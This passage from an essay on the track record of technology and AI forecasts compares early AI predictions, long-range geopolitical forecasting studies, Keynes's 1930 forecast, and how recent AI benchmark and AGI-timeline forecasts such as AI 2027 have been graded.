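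Both may still happen. A forecast that something will come eventually, like Mechanize's undated claim about automation, can be proved right but never wrong, which makes this method's record look better than it is.

Just as birds showed that flight was possible, the human brain shows that a physical system can do all the work humans do. That is a good reason to think a machine could too, but it can't be used to predict when one will.

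### Sixty years of predictions about AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' and non-experts' predictions looked much the same, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively.

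More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open. If people were responding to real progress, we would expect their dates to converge as the evidence came in, but the paper found no sign of this. According to the paper, experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever had such feedback.

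They also compared two famous forecasts. In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would work for two months on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The proposers expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He argued that early successes would keep giving way to unexpected difficulties, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language.

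Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a careful reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group, whose members had built computers and had a detailed plan. But Dreyfus was right about the next few decades. He also went too far, suggesting that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that no work with them could lead directly to intelligence, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

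Whether the Dartmouth group or Dreyfus seems the better forecaster depends on when we judge them. In 2014, the paper reported that nobody had yet completed the Dartmouth tasks. Today's AI systems use language fluently and solve problems that once only people could. The Dartmouth group were badly wrong about when this would happen, but largely right that digital computers could do it. Dreyfus was right that it would take longer than they expected, but he underestimated what digital computers could eventually do.

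The study's most detailed grading is of predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who extrapolated trends in computing. Armstrong and colleagues split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing him two extra years. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. This is quite good for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but reviews that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues think his model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, deserves more trust than his judgment. They found every forecaster they studied overconfident.

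### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that he could grade, because the foundation he worked for wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that he could learn little from them. Some were precise enough to grade. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high, and a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million, when it was about 370. But a 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can grade that without deciding what counts as reliable.

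Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each one, but very overconfident if they were 90% confident. Muehlhauser usually had no forecasts from a simple method to compare theirs with, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasters were skilled or had chosen easy questions.

The best study since then avoids several of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also predicted changes to national borders. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance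 from what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25. These are the averages:

| | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters | Always giving the overall rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups therefore did better than someone who knew only how often such changes would happen, a rate nobody could have known in advance. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders.

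In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where an event happened than to one where it didn't. Specialists forecasting whether countries would declare nuclear weapons did this about 98% of the time when looking five years ahead and 97% at 25 years. For border changes, the figure fell from 86% to 75% over the same periods. One explanation is that building a bomb requires a known set of materials, skills and motives, whereas borders change for many reasons. By the same reasoning, AI capabilities, which depend on measurable inputs such as computing power, should be easier to predict than a loss of human control, which could happen in many ways.

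The nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they suspect many of the questions were easy. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance on average, higher than the other forecasters did. If Iran had tested a bomb and its neighbors had followed, the specialists' advantage would soon have disappeared.

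### Two forecasts that resemble the claims about AI

The nuclear case also tests arguments from competition. On one theory of international relations, countries can't rely on others to protect them, so those with nuclear-armed rivals will build their own weapons if they can. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there could eventually be 25 or more nuclear powers, but in 2023 there were nine.

The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the non-specialists in Tetlock's study did worse because they reasoned in this way. For eight countries that were likely to build a bomb according to the theory but hadn't, the non-specialists gave an average chance of 19% and the specialists 15%. For the three that had, the non-specialists gave 52% and the specialists 73%. These averages fit her suggestion, though the difference for the eight countries is small. Tetlock and colleagues think the better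 forecasters also considered sanctions and domestic politics, which can outweigh the pressure to compete.

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test of whether people can refuse a decisive technology. The history partly supports their view, since several countries built the bomb. But Germany and Japan could have built one and didn't, partly because the United States protects them. A government or company that held back from AI might have no such protector, so the comparison is better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely.

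The closest precedent for the claim about automation is a 1930 forecast by the economist John Maynard Keynes. He predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already risen about that much, but full-time employees still work more than thirty hours a week. Keynes was right about the economic trend but misjudged what people would do with the gains. Higher productivity alone hasn't reduced working hours as much as he expected, though automation still could.

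### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to grade because they use numbers and short deadlines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

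| Measure | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard math problems (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
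| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did best on test scores. They predicted about half the revenue the companies reached and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so we can't use a good one-year record to decide whose view of the 2030s to believe.

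The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, recalls that his 2021 essay correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy. Both happened in 2022, earlier than the 2024 and 2025 he had expected. The surge of AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

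In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), another author explains that they made specific predictions even when any particular one was unlikely. The detail allowed them to grade themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, so the scenario's superintelligence would arrive around May 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted date is mid-2030.

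The 65% figure depends on how they combine the measures. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of those predictions are about computing power. The result for METR's time horizon also depends on which curve they compare it with. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central version of their model, but 66% as fast as in the graph they first published, which contained an error.

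Kurzweil's reviews suggest that people may grade their own forecasts too generously, but these authors were stricter than at least one outsider. They had predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, and they called progress surprisingly slow because the actual best was 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the forecast remarkably close, noting that another model reached 82% in late September.

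By December 2026, some new evidence supported the scenario and some counted against it. One of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The scenario predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.6 times. But a model running at the scenario's speed predicted that AI would by now have an 80% success rate on coding tasks of about three working weeks. The test-based estimates that Naam used this autumn put that length at about nine hours. The deadline for the largest prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, is still a year away.

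### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

More cautious forecasters have often underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. On average, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The institute has since found that the median expert on its newer panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

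Individuals who make bold public predictions tend to err the other way. Each year on LessWrong, jessicata grades a collection of AI predictions, and most of those about 2025 were too optimistic about AI's abilities. As jessicata acknowledges, people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to publish predictions. One of the 2025 thinkers graded was Dario Amodei, who said that year that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction was judged false for September 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own products and systems, so Amodei's prediction was more accurate about the change than about its timing.

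Anthropic also predicted AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. We will know within months whether the prediction was right.

Forecast dates for general AI have moved later as well as earlier. After the sharp drop between 2021 and 2023, the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, so the expected wait hardly changed over those nineteen months. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also moved later during 2025. Revising a date can be a sensible response to evidence, but a wait that stays the same length for years would repeat the pattern that Armstrong and colleagues found.

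### Gaps in the record

Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for each method from this record, because too few cases have a clear result. A method that has been right three times out of three could still have a quite low true success rate, since one that is right only 37% of the time would do that about 5% of the time. The tests on 53 technologies give trend forecasting a much larger sample, but they cover costs, not the technologies' effects on society.

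Any prediction of human extinction that we can check will have failed, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. These failures are therefore weak evidence that extinction can't happen. They are better evidence against the methods behind the predictions, and so count against new forecasts that use the same methods.

There is also no past case of a technology that did most of the research needed to improve itself. The 1960 population forecast involved a similar feedback loop, but people did the inventing. Human researchers also set the pace in every other case here, including the 19 years between Clarke's proposal and the first satellite of the kind he described. Suppose half that time went on research and half on building and testing rockets. If AI had done the research ten times as fast, the wait would have fallen to about ten and a half years. To bring it below nine and a half,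 AI would have had to speed up the building and testing too.
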